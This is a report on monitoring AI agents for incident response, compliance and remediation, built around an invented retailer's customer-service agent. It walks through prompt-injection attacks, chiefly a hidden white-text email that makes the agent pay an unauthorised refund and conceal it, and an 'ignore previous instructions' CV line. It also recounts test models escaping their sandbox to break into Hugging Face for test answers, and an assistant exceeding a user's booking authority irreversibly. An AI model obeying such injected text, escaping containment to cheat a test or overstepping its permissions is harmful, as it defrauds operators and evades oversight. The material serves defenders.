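# Monitoring tools for AI security teams: incident response, compliance and vulnerability remediation

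## AI systems, security teams and the tools they use

An AI security team protects an organisation's AI systems and responds when someone attacks them or when the systems act outside their limits. Its monitoring tools record what the systems do, search the records for signs of trouble and store them for later investigation. The general term for these records is telemetry, the data a system emits about its own activity.

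Most of this work grew out of ordinary cyber security. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it jointly, and their reason is that AI systems run on software and hardware, operate over networks and face many of the same threats as any other IT. A newcomer therefore needs to understand both how AI applications work and how security teams work.

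### The parts of an AI application

At the centre is a model, in most current business applications a large language model: a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, the text likely to follow. By itself it can only return text. The rest of the application is software that decides which text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out. The usual parts are these:

- The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which the software places ahead of every conversation.
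- Retrieved documents are passages that a search component, the retriever, picks from a collection and adds to the model's input. It typically turns the question into a list of numbers and looks for the passages whose numbers lie closest.
- Memory is whatever the software keeps between calls to the model, such as the conversation so far, intermediate results and working notes.
- Tools are functions outside the model, for example a database lookup, a web browser or a payment system.
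- Credentials are the keys and tokens with which the application identifies itself to those outside systems. They determine what it may do there.

A model calls a tool by producing text in an agreed format that names the tool and supplies the details. The surrounding code (often called the orchestrator), not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways to attack such systems, therefore recommends that developers treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and check its output before anything executes. The survey also separates trusted parts, whose compromise would undermine the whole system, from untrusted ones. The trusted parts are the model and its system prompt, the layer that runs tools, the store of secrets and the index of company documents. The untrusted parts include user input, outside content and tool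 results. Text from the untrusted parts reaches the trusted ones at a few identifiable points, which are good places to keep a record.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. With a plain chatbot, a person decides what to do with each answer. An agent plans a step, selects a tool, has the software run it, reads the result and repeats the process until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. The six agencies add that agents work towards loosely specified objectives without continuous human involvement, and that some can create further agents for parts of a task. The damage an agent can do depends largely on its credentials. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then approve payments,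 and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every request.

Things can also go wrong without an attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system so that it could book beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, a step that the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The term "AI incident" covers events in which somebody attacks or misuses an AI system and events in which the system acts outside its authorised limits, provided that harm follows or is likely.

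### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system sends a model each applicant's CV, with instructions to score whether the CV meets the job's requirements. One applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may treat that line as an instruction instead of as part of the data it is scoring.

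The applicant never used the recruiter's system, which makes this an indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat box. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists web pages, documents, emails and support tickets as places where attackers hide indirect injections, all of which companies want agents to read.

Developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody enters database commands into a form on a website, by writing queries so that the database engine never interprets user input as a command. David C argues that prompt injection looks similar but has no equivalent fix, because a language model does not process instructions and data differently. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a single stream of text. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to the operator's instructions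 or by marking outside content as data. Blocking known phrases helps less, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it.

His preferred comparison is the "confused deputy", a high-privilege program tricked into acting for somebody with low privileges. This comparison leads to different advice, which is to use ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement to limit what the system can do. He repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model handling information from some party should have only that party's privileges. He also recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity. If he is right about the rest, the case for monitoring is strong, because some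 injections will get past every preventive measure and somebody has to notice them.

### The security cycle

Security teams already have a routine for problems they cannot fully prevent. They record activity, detect and investigate what looks wrong, contain the incident, remediate its cause and report to the people who need to know. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or continuing. Remediation means removing the weakness that made it possible and checking that the weakness is gone.

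*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard American reference. It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. Most events are unimportant. Under the legal definition it uses, an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks or threatens to break the law, security policies or acceptable-use rules. The gym assistant fits the second half of that definition better than the first, because it was working for a real customer.

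The 2012 edition of the same guide showed incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection, containment and recovery, followed by a review that informed the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then relatively rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they want teams to share lessons as soon as they find them. They also describe many more participants. Incident handlers verify that an incident has happened, collect evidence, limit the damage and look for the cause. The organisation's leadership may need to decide whether to shut down a critical service, lawyers advise on legal consequences, and the owners of the affected systems know what to restore first. Outside suppliers may hold part of the evidence or part of the authority to act. A company that rents its model from an AI developer has one more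 such supplier.

### SIEM, EDR and traces

Two conventional tools do much of the recording and detecting. The first is security information and event management (SIEM), a system that collects logs from many sources and raises alerts based on them. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM compares the logs with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules that correlate logs from different sources. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an account logs in from an unfamiliar country and then downloads an unusual number of files, even though neither event would look alarming alone.

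A SIEM's effectiveness depends on the logs it receives. The same guidance gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, which manage user accounts, leaving the SIEM without data from the other two. A SIEM can also miss real incidents if its rules are too lax, or overwhelm staff with false alarms if they are too broad. Some organisations connect the SIEM to a SOAR product, which automatically carries out prepared responses such as revoking a credential.

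The second tool is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches processes and files on a computer and can isolate that computer from the network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* puts EDR first in its rough order of sources to feed into a SIEM. The EDR entries include programs launched, files downloaded, network connections, scheduled tasks and recently run commands. EDR gives detail about individual computers, which the SIEM combines with logs from across the organisation. For mail systems, the list includes the sender, recipients, subject, attachment names and reputation of the sending address, but not the body of the message, where an instruction to an email-reading agent would appear.

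AI applications therefore also need traces. A trace is the linked record of one session, containing the inputs, retrieved documents, model outputs, tool calls and their results. It is made up of records called spans, one for each operation. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises telemetry, has been extending its formats to cover AI. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, one span represents one call to a model, which either generates a response or requests a tool call. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers agents and gives examples of their tasks, such as replying to a colleague by email and completing a financial transaction. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, uses these formats and requires every span in a conversation to carry the same identifier, so that investigators can tell which model calls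 belong together.

### Pellworth, an invented company

Pellworth is a fictional online retailer of household goods, and all the figures about it are invented. Its customer-service agent handles 100,000 sessions a day and makes five model calls in each. It reads customers' emails, looks up orders, searches the company's policies, sends replies and issues refunds of up to $200 without human approval.

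Pellworth's managers have gone further than the six agencies advise, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of the agencies' scenarios resembles Pellworth's arrangement. In it, an attacker compromises a poorly vetted scheduling component used by an agent that sorts support tickets. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. Pellworth's agent also breaks the Willison and Bista rule by design. Any customer can write to the agent, which can issue refunds through a payment system that customers cannot log in to themselves.

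A normal session begins when a customer emails to say that a kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and asks for a refund. The orchestrator opens a session, gives it an identifier and sends the system prompt and the email to the model. The first model call produces a request to look up the order, which is for a $38 kettle delivered four days earlier. The second produces a search of the policy documents, and the retriever returns a passage that allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days. The third produces a request for a $38 refund. Ordinary code checks that the amount is below $200 and no more than the price paid, then passes the request to the payment system with the agent's credential. The fourth model call produces a reply to the customer and a request for the mail tool to send it. The fifth produces a two-line note, which the orchestrator saves to the customer's ticket before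 it closes the session.

| Step | Records in the trace | Record in another system |
|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | Session, with its identifier and the email's text | Mail log: sender, recipient, subject |
| Order lookup | Model call 1; tool call and result | Order database: query by the agent's account |
| Policy search | Model call 2; retrieval, with the passage returned | Document store: file opened |
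| Refund | Model call 3; tool call and result | Payment system: amount, card, credential used |
| Reply | Model call 4; tool call and result | Mail log: outgoing message |
| Ticket note | Model call 5 | Ticket system: note and closing time |

The trace holds ten records: one for the session, five for model calls and four for the actions the model requested. Six more records are in other systems. EDR on the server adds very little here, because the program and the addresses it connects to are the same as in every other session.

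If every session resembled this one, Pellworth's traces would grow by a million records a day. Half of those would be model calls, an average of nearly six a second. A person who read one session a minute for eight hours would get through 480, or about 0.5% of the day's total. People at Pellworth can therefore read only the sessions flagged by software or mentioned in a complaint.

### Three uses for the same records

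Suppose Pellworth's finance department notices that kettle refunds have tripled. The cause may be a bad batch, or someone may have found wording that makes the agent pay out. Three groups will want the session records, each for a different purpose.

For AI incidents, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises incident responders to establish which users and sessions were involved, what prompts or retrieved content the model received, which tools it called and whether any data left the organisation. Responders also need to know whether the activity is still going on, so they need the records within minutes.

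Compliance staff need to be able to prove what the company did. An auditor may ask, months later, whether the $200 limit was in force that morning, who had permission to change it and when the team stepped in. Speed hardly matters by then, but the records must still exist and any changes to them must be detectable.

The engineers responsible for remediation have to find out what must change. The weakness might be in the system prompt, an edited policy document, a check missing from the refund code or a credential with too many permissions. To tell which, they need the text the model received and the version of each component at the time, which is more detail than the responders needed to stop the refunds.

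All three jobs fail without records. The Isle of Man centre warns that without records of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove what data was accessed or how somebody manipulated the system. The records don't all have to be in one product. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies strongly discourage using a SIEM to store every log, because the volume raises costs and makes the analysis worse, and they point organisations whose main concern is compliance towards cheaper storage. Pellworth could send its refund alerts to the SIEM and keep the full traces elsewhere, as long as both include the session identifier.

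## How monitoring an AI system differs from conventional security monitoring

Pellworth's SIEM and EDR already cover its servers, mail and payment system. Whether the security team also needs traces depends on how far attacks on an AI agent differ from attacks on other software. People who think they differ a lot give five main reasons:

- The evidence lies in the meaning of text.
- The harmful act may use valid credentials and approved tools.
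- The same input can give different outputs.
- The agent can be victim and actor at once.
- The fix may be a change in the model's behaviour or permissions as well as a software patch.

All five hold for some incidents and fail for others. An attack on Pellworth's agent gives a case to test them on.

### One attack in four sets of records

A customer bought a $180 coffee machine from Pellworth eight months ago. It works, but the customer wants a refund, and Pellworth refunds damaged goods only within 30 days. The customer emails to ask how long the warranty lasts. The email also contains a paragraph below the signature, in white text on a white background, written to look like a message from Pellworth's returns team. It claims that the team inspected the machine, found it cracked and approved a full refund, and it tells the assistant to pay without mentioning the refund in the reply.

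If the injection works, the session follows the same steps, in the same order, as the legitimate refund for the cracked kettle. The $180 is within both of the refund code's limits, so the code passes the request to the payment system. The reply politely answers the warranty question, and the ticket note records only that question.

| Source | What it records | What an analyst could conclude |
|---|---|---|
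| Web log of the agent's outgoing requests | Requests to the model, payment and mail services, all with status 200 (success) | The service was working |
| SIEM | An email's sender and subject; an order lookup; a $180 refund made with the agent's usual credential | A customer wrote in and received a refund within the limit |
| EDR | The usual program connecting to the usual addresses | Nothing new ran on the server |
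| Trace | The whole email, including the white text; the delivery date; the 30-day policy; the refund request; a reply and a note that omit the refund | Somebody planted an instruction, and the agent followed it against company policy |

In a similar example from *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, and the network traffic shows only another successful request. A model's replies may not reveal an attack either. *Silent Egress* (2026) criticises earlier research for judging injections mainly by the text a model produces, because an agent often does the most damage through tool calls, file operations and network requests that its final answer doesn't mention.

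Pellworth's SIEM could detect more than the table shows. A rule comparing each refund's date with the delivery date would catch this refund, and both dates are in ordinary databases. The rule works because the customer broke a policy that Pellworth can express in numbers. If the machine had arrived last week, the same white text would have produced a refund that passed every such check.

### Evidence in the meaning of text

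*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber built to monitor its employees' coding agents. The paper criticises EDR for recording that an agent wrote a file but not the prompt that led to it, the agent's reasoning or the tools it called. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent instead reads the user's SSH keys, which open connections to other machines, and sends a web request. EDR could record both actions, but developers' programs also read SSH keys for legitimate reasons. This case is suspicious because summarising a ticket doesn't require a key.

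Uber's experience in production is less favourable to the argument. Over ten months, on more than 7,200 computers, the most common real finding was credentials accidentally leaked outside the company. The team then added a simple check that searches prompts for strings that look like secrets and blocks them before they reach the agent. It flagged 212 unique credentials, of which 206 were real. Li and colleagues report that such checks work well when an attack has a fixed pattern but fail when detection requires understanding what a tool does or what company policy allows.

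So a detector doesn't always need to interpret language, but this one did need the prompts, which EDR does not normally collect. Pellworth would be in the same position, because even a crude search for white text requires the body of the email.

### Valid credentials and approved tools

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a threat on high-performance computing clusters that it calls the "hijacked authorized agent", an AI agent with valid credentials that an attacker takes over through injected text. The agent then sends data out through its encrypted connection to the language-model service. Intrusion detection and data loss prevention, which searches outgoing traffic for confidential material, have difficulty interpreting that connection.

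A SIEM can often catch an intruder who uses a stolen password because something about the account's use changes, such as the network address or the time of day. Nothing like that changed at Pellworth. The request came from the right server and program, for an amount the agent was allowed to pay.

A dishonest employee is a closer comparison, because employees also use their own accounts and computers. Companies catch some dishonest employees by looking at totals over time, and Pellworth's finance department could notice a tripling of refunds the same way. A single $180 payment among 100,000 daily sessions would not show up in the totals, so the team would need the trace to find it early.

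### Different outputs from the same input

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators should mainly reconstruct events from logs rather than rerun the attack.

Suppose the coffee-machine email produces a refund a quarter of the time and each run is independent. The chance that *n* test runs produce no refund is then 0.75 to the power *n*. An engineer who tries the email five times has a 24% chance of seeing no refund and wrongly concluding that the agent is safe. It takes 11 runs to bring that chance below 5%, assuming the model and its settings have not changed since the attack.

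Randomness also makes normal behaviour harder to describe. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent told to fix a bug may read files, compile code and run tests in an order nobody specified. A rule that watches only one program, such as the version-control tool git, fails if the agent gets the same result with a different command.

Keeping traces can help defenders detect failed attempts. If the attacker sends the email from 20 accounts, about five attempts will succeed and 15 will fail. The failures look like ordinary warranty questions in the mail and payment logs, but the traces of all 20 sessions contain the white text, so the team may find the attack before the first refund.

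Some conventional attacks are unreliable too, such as those that depend on precise timing. Attacks on language models are normally unreliable, so a good record of the original session is more valuable.

### An agent as victim and actor

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), like David C, calls an agent influenced by injected text a "confused deputy". Pellworth's agent was both the target of the email and the account that paid out. A responder with only the payment log might suspect a stolen credential and suspend the account, which would stop refunds for every customer. With the trace, the responder can find and block the email's sender, search other sessions for the same text, and leave the agent running with a lower limit.

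Like a hacked web server that attacks its neighbours, an AI agent can be both the victim of one attack and the source of another. Investigators of a hacked server know to ask how someone took control of it. An agent may have been taken over by a paragraph of text, in which case there is no malicious program to find on the server.

Some incidents, like the gym assistant's, have no hidden attacker. To tell them apart from prompt injections, responders have to see what the agent read before it acted.

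### Fixes beyond a patch

After most conventional incidents, engineers install a patch and check that the old attack no longer works. Meghnagi and colleagues list other remedies for AI systems, including a stricter system prompt, new filters, fewer permissions, further training and a newer model version. Each can change behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so they advise repeating security and functional tests afterwards.

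These remedies differ in strength. Like David C, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says a better system prompt is unlikely to remove prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that detectors force an attacker to fool two systems but cannot guarantee that every attack fails. It too favors limits built into the application around the model.

Pellworth has at least three options:

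- It can tell the model, in the system prompt, to ignore instructions in emails. This may lower the success rate, by an amount the team would have to measure.
- It can cut the limit for unattended refunds from $200 to $50. This would have stopped the $180 payment, at the cost of sending more honest customers to human staff.
- It can add a date check to the refund code. This would stop every late refund, whatever the model requests.

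The date check is an ordinary patch and probably the best of the three for this incident. But the model can still mistake a customer's text for an instruction, and the next attacker might ask for somebody's address instead of money. Pellworth therefore has to keep looking for injections after fixing the refund code.

### The argument for dedicated detection and response

In the position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that applications built on language models need their own detection and response. The paper reports no experiments.

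1. **Some failures will always get through.** No sizeable piece of software is free of defects, and the unpredictability of language models rules out the formal guarantees that engineers can sometimes give for other components. David C's account of prompt injection supports this as far as the model is concerned. It is less convincing for the whole application, because engineers can still establish that Pellworth's refund code never pays more than $200.

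2. **Failures can begin at many points.** The paper divides a session into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivery of the answer, and places 14 categories of threat across them, from prompt injection to model theft. A monitor that reads only the first prompt and last answer would miss many of them.

3. **Prevention covers only part of the problem.** Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, happens at intervals and reflects the attacks that testers thought of. Guardrails, which filter inputs, outputs or actions, judge separate steps without seeing the whole session. Training makes models safer without making them perfect. The criticism of guardrails depends on the product, since a company could give one the entire session to judge.

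4. **Ordinary software faces the same limits, and security teams respond by monitoring it.** Zhang and colleagues use EDR as their model here, meaning the whole practice of watching deployed systems and responding to failures.

5. **Existing monitoring does not carry over.** Conventional faults usually have visible symptoms and well-defined signatures. Failures of language models often depend on context and resist such descriptions.

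If all five hold, a company needs monitoring designed for these applications, with specified records for each threat.

Whether the monitoring has to be new depends on the fifth premise, which the paper's own recommendations support only in part. For prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the identity and a digital fingerprint of every retrieved document and checking tool results for text that reads like a command. For tampering with an agent's memory, they recommend logging every change to it. Conventional tools rarely collect any of this. But a conventional security team can already follow some of their other recommendations. For a poisoned model file, they recommend checksums, logs of the store that holds the models, and alerts when another program attaches to the running model. For floods of requests, they begin with error counts at the network gateway.

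The paper also describes practical obstacles. A complicated but legitimate instruction can look like an attack, and using a language model to interpret the text slows the application down. Companies that sell access to closed models reveal too little for a thorough outside audit. This limits some of the paper's own proposals, such as tracking changes in a model's internal states, which customers renting the model usually cannot see.

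Uber's system gives some evidence that dedicated detection can work. Li and colleagues tested it on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. It found 28 of the attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three other detectors built for AI agents each found 8 to 17 attacks and wrongly flagged 30 to 40 harmless tasks. In production, however, analysts judged 34% of the Uber system's alerts to be real, 17% accurate but harmless (mostly Uber's own security tests) and 49% false. The developers also built the benchmark, and they compared their system with other AI detectors, not with a well-run SIEM or EDR. Pellworth therefore can't tell from these results how much it would gain over its existing tools.

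### The argument for conventional tools

Elastic, a vendor of SIEM and endpoint security software, analyzed the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with some of their usual refusals reduced. They found a previously unknown flaw in software at the edge of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained solutions to the tests. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions over roughly five days.

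Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers can already switch on:

- **Entry.** A malicious dataset made a processing program reveal local files and then run the attackers' code. Existing rules look for such a program suddenly starting a command shell or a download tool.
- **Theft of credentials.** The agents collected cloud keys and other secrets. Existing rules watch for programs that gather secrets from a server's settings or search its files for them.
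- **Movement between systems.** The agents used the stolen credentials on Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers, and in the company's cloud accounts. Rules flag rapid reading of many secrets, unusual checks of permissions and keys used from new addresses.
- **Outside control.** The agents kept moving their control channel between public services, such as sites for sharing text. Rules flag unusual destinations and data that a program encodes shortly before sending it.

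Most of these rules need no information about a model's prompts or reasoning. Elastic advises customers to watch for outcomes, such as access to credentials, even when a program they trust is responsible. This is good advice because an agent acting on hosts, networks and accounts has to start programs, open files and log in, and conventional tools record those actions whether a person or an agent performs them. A victim in Hugging Face's position has little choice but to rely on these records, because another organisation holds the agents' traces.

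The evidence is less convincing than the argument. Elastic matched its rules to public accounts after the event, does not claim complete coverage, and used mock data to replay the intrusion through its alert-sorting product. This doesn't establish that the rules would have fired at Hugging Face or how many false alarms would have accompanied the real alerts. According to Elastic, AI-assisted sorting of ordinary security telemetry surfaced the real intrusion first. That supports the value of conventional records, though a language model helped read them.

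Elastic's list also contains some rules specific to AI, such as one for a generative-AI program that opens sensitive files. To apply such a rule, the software has to identify which programs are AI agents. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested ways of doing this on one Windows workstation with 12 artificial agents, along with AI components and harmless programs. Two rules based on behaviour alone also flagged every "behavioural twin", meaning the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. Their own detector, which also used the identity of the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs, but it detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test is too small to predict performance across a company, but it shows why behaviour alone may not be enough to identify agents.

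The choice of incident also affects how much Elastic's rules can detect. At Hugging Face, the agents broke in, stole credentials and moved between servers. The agent at Pellworth used its normal access to make a payment that looked normal, so Elastic's rules would have had very little to match.

Coding agents fall between these cases, because they read untrusted text and also run commands. Zheng and colleagues asked one to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server, using a command disguised as part of the build. An application trace might show only that the agent ran a script, and a system monitor would record the file access but not the reason for it, so either record alone would be incomplete. The researchers' tool combined the model's decrypted traffic with system events,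 reduced 521 events to 37 and passed them to a second model, which judged the actions inconsistent with the task. This was a single demonstration by the tool's developers.

### Choosing records for each type of incident

The two sides disagree more about data than about organisation. IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC*, another vendor's view, warns that attackers can corrupt an AI system's decisions while its logs look normal and every access is authorised. Yet it recommends extending the existing security operations centre, the team that handles alerts, and feeding AI findings into its SIEM. Meghnagi and colleagues also advise companies to extend their incident response instead of rebuilding it. That seems right for Pellworth, which would otherwise have two teams investigating the same refund. The table shows the records a team needs in order to recognise and explain each type of incident.

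| Incident | Telemetry needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text makes an agent misuse an approved business tool | AI, with business records to confirm the loss | The instruction appears only in the trace, and the action looks normal elsewhere |
| A user talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data | AI | The web log shows a successful request |
| An agent exceeds its user's wishes without an attacker | AI, with records from the affected service | The team has to compare the request with the action |
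| Somebody alters a document that an agent relies on | Both | The document store shows who changed it; traces show which sessions used it |
| Injected text makes a coding agent run harmful commands | Both | The trace gives the origin; EDR shows what the commands did |
| A flood of requests or an endless series of tool calls | Both | Gateway logs show the load; traces show which prompt caused the calls |
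| Somebody steals an agent's credential and uses it elsewhere | Conventional | The address or pattern of use changes |
| Somebody replaces a model file | Conventional | Checksums and storage logs reveal the change |
| An employee installs an unapproved agent | Conventional, plus a list of known AI services | The company has no traces from an agent it doesn't know about |
| Another organisation's agent breaks into company servers | Conventional | The victim can observe the actions but has no access to the agent's traces |

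## Deciding what to record and how to keep it

Only the trace could explain Pellworth's coffee-machine refund. But a trace records only what developers set it to record, and standard tracing settings leave out the text of emails and replies. Pellworth's security team therefore has to decide before an incident what its traces should include. It also has to decide how long to keep them, who may read them and how to tell whether anyone has altered them.

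### Fields and the questions they answer

Most of the fields below come from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's published list of records for investigating incidents that involve language models. The last column shows what each field would contain for the coffee-machine session.

| Field | Question | Coffee-machine session |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | Who started the session? | The customer's account and email address |
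| Agent identity | Which agent acted, and with which credential? | Customer-service agent; its payment credential |
| Model and system-prompt version | Which model and standing instructions were in force? | Exact model name; prompt version 41 |
| Input | What text did the model receive? | The whole email, including the white text |
| Retrieved document identifiers | Which passages did it read? | Returns policy, version 7 |
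| Output | What did the model produce? | The warranty answer and the ticket note |
| Tool name and arguments | What exactly did the model ask for? | Refund; $180; order number; card |
| Result | Did it happen? | Paid, with the payment system's reference |
| Approval | Did a person authorise this action? | None, because the amount was below $200 |
| Guard decision | Which automatic check ran, and with what verdict? | Refund code: amount allowed |
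| Synchronised time | In what order did events happen? | Time of each step, on a clock shared by all systems |
| Trace identifier | Which records belong together? | The same value in every record of the session |

A guard may be ordinary code, like Pellworth's refund limit, or a guard classifier, which is a small model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or suspicious.

A record of the tool an agent called is of little use without the call's arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft Internet standard for agent identity has seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. At Pellworth, a record of "refund" without the amount and the card would hardly help an investigator.

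The request and the action can also differ. If the model requests a $250 refund and the refund code blocks it, someone reading a log of requests alone would think the money was paid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that separates what the model proposed from what the software ran and what changed as a result. It also has fields for the guard's verdict, any human approval, the sources the model read, the software versions and, when one agent delegates to another, the agent that made the request.

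The researchers tested the value of separate fields on a simulated prompt injection. A text search for guard decisions in plain logs returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the right field returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so the difference may be smaller in a real investigation.

The recorder from Bindschaedler and colleagues leaves out the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Uber's developers consider it worth recording. Pellworth could store it where the provider supplies it, but the email, the tool call and the payment are enough to establish what happened.

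Clock accuracy matters when a question depends on the order of events. In a case Zhao invented for teaching, a server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock were five seconds slow, it would log the delivery at 10:02:10, and the email would appear to have left before the person approved it.

The same case shows why the source of an approval matters. For another email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server that issues approvals has no record of one. The company's policy requires an approval tied to the recipient and the attached file, so Zhao counts the email as a violation, provided the server's log is complete. If Pellworth wants managers to approve larger refunds, it should take the approval record, including the order and the amount, from the system where they sign in.

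Some evidence lies outside any session. The Isle of Man centre also lists changes to permissions, model versions, guardrails and connected tools. Changes to logging settings belong on that list too because, as Dehghantanha notes, an insider could disable logging to prepare for a later attack.

### Where to collect the records

| Collection point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Prompts, retrieved passages, tool calls, results and session identifiers | Steps without recording code; anything a fault or an attacker suppresses |
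| Model gateway | Model calls from every application that uses it | Retrieval and tools inside an application; calls that bypass the gateway |
| Provider audit interface | The supplier's own record of how a customer used its service | What the customer's software did with the answer; anything the supplier does not keep |
| Host and network | Programs, files and connections, including unexpected ones | The purpose of an action; the contents of encrypted connections |

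Application code is the natural place to start recording, because the orchestrator handles the email, the policy passage and every tool call. Automatic tracing may not cover functions that a company writes itself, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording code to those by hand. Pellworth's refund function is probably one of these functions.

A model gateway is a server through which a company routes its model calls. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes the gateway that Wang's company, TrueFoundry, sells. The gateway records which model an application requested, which one responded, how long the call took and how many tokens it used, so each team does not have to build its own logging for these details. Wang says that a gateway does not give a complete agent trace.

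Providers' audit interfaces vary by service. Microsoft Purview, for example, supplies audit logs for Microsoft's Copilot assistants. A provider's record is useful because it comes from outside the customer's systems. But if Pellworth rents its model, the provider can tell whether a refund went through only from what the application reports.

Host and network tools can reveal activity that nobody planned to record, such as a server that connects directly to a model provider and bypasses the gateway.

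Pellworth could reasonably collect full traces from the application, record model calls at a gateway run by another team, and keep using its payment, mail and order logs. The application should pass the trace identifier to the gateway and to the payment, mail and order systems. Otherwise investigators have to match records by time and amount, which is unreliable when several customers receive $38 refunds in the same minute.

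### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions give these fields common names so that different products can interpret the same trace. For every model call, the specification requires only the type of operation, such as "chat", and the provider. It requires the conversation identifier and the requested model when they are available. It recommends recording token counts, the reason the model stopped and the exact model that generated the response, which may differ from the one requested.

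Developers have to opt in to recording most of the evidence of a prompt injection, including the system prompt, input and output messages, retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry makes this content optional because it is often sensitive and large. With the default settings, Pellworth's trace would show that its agent called the refund tool, but not the amount, the white text or the reply.

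The specification offers three patterns:

- **Record no content.** This is the default.
- **Put the content in the spans.** This suits test environments and other cases where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules.
- **Store the content elsewhere and put a reference in the span.** OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the two stores can have different access controls.

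Pellworth needs the third pattern and would have to choose its own format for the references, because the specification does not yet define a common one.

It would also have to add some fields, because OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no attribute specifically for a human approval or a guard's decision. A developer could record the guard's verdict as an evaluation result, which has a name, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail" and an explanation. An approval needs a custom field.

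The conventions are not yet stable, and their official status is "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says they are now in a separate repository. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release in the new repository on 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the AI conventions. Version 1.37, for instance, renamed the field that records the provider.

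Renaming a field can break monitoring without producing an error. OpenTelemetry tells libraries built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names until users opt in to the new ones, so two applications in the same company may use different names for one field. A detection rule that searches for only one name would miss the other application. Pellworth can adopt the conventions now, but it should record the version with each trace and retest its rules after every library update.

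### Full capture, sampling and hashes

Pellworth makes 500,000 model calls a day. If the record of each call takes up 20 KB, the sum is:

500,000 × 20 KB = 10 GB a day

10 GB × 180 days = 1.8 TB

That much data fits on one ordinary hard disk. A second copy and a search index of the same size would bring the total to 5.4 TB, which is still manageable outside a SIEM.

Much of this data is repeated, because the application sends the system prompt and the conversation so far with every call. If the system prompt and tool descriptions account for 12 of the 20 KB, Pellworth could store each version once and attach only its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content) to each call. The remaining 8 KB per call comes to about 720 GB over 180 days, with no loss of evidence.

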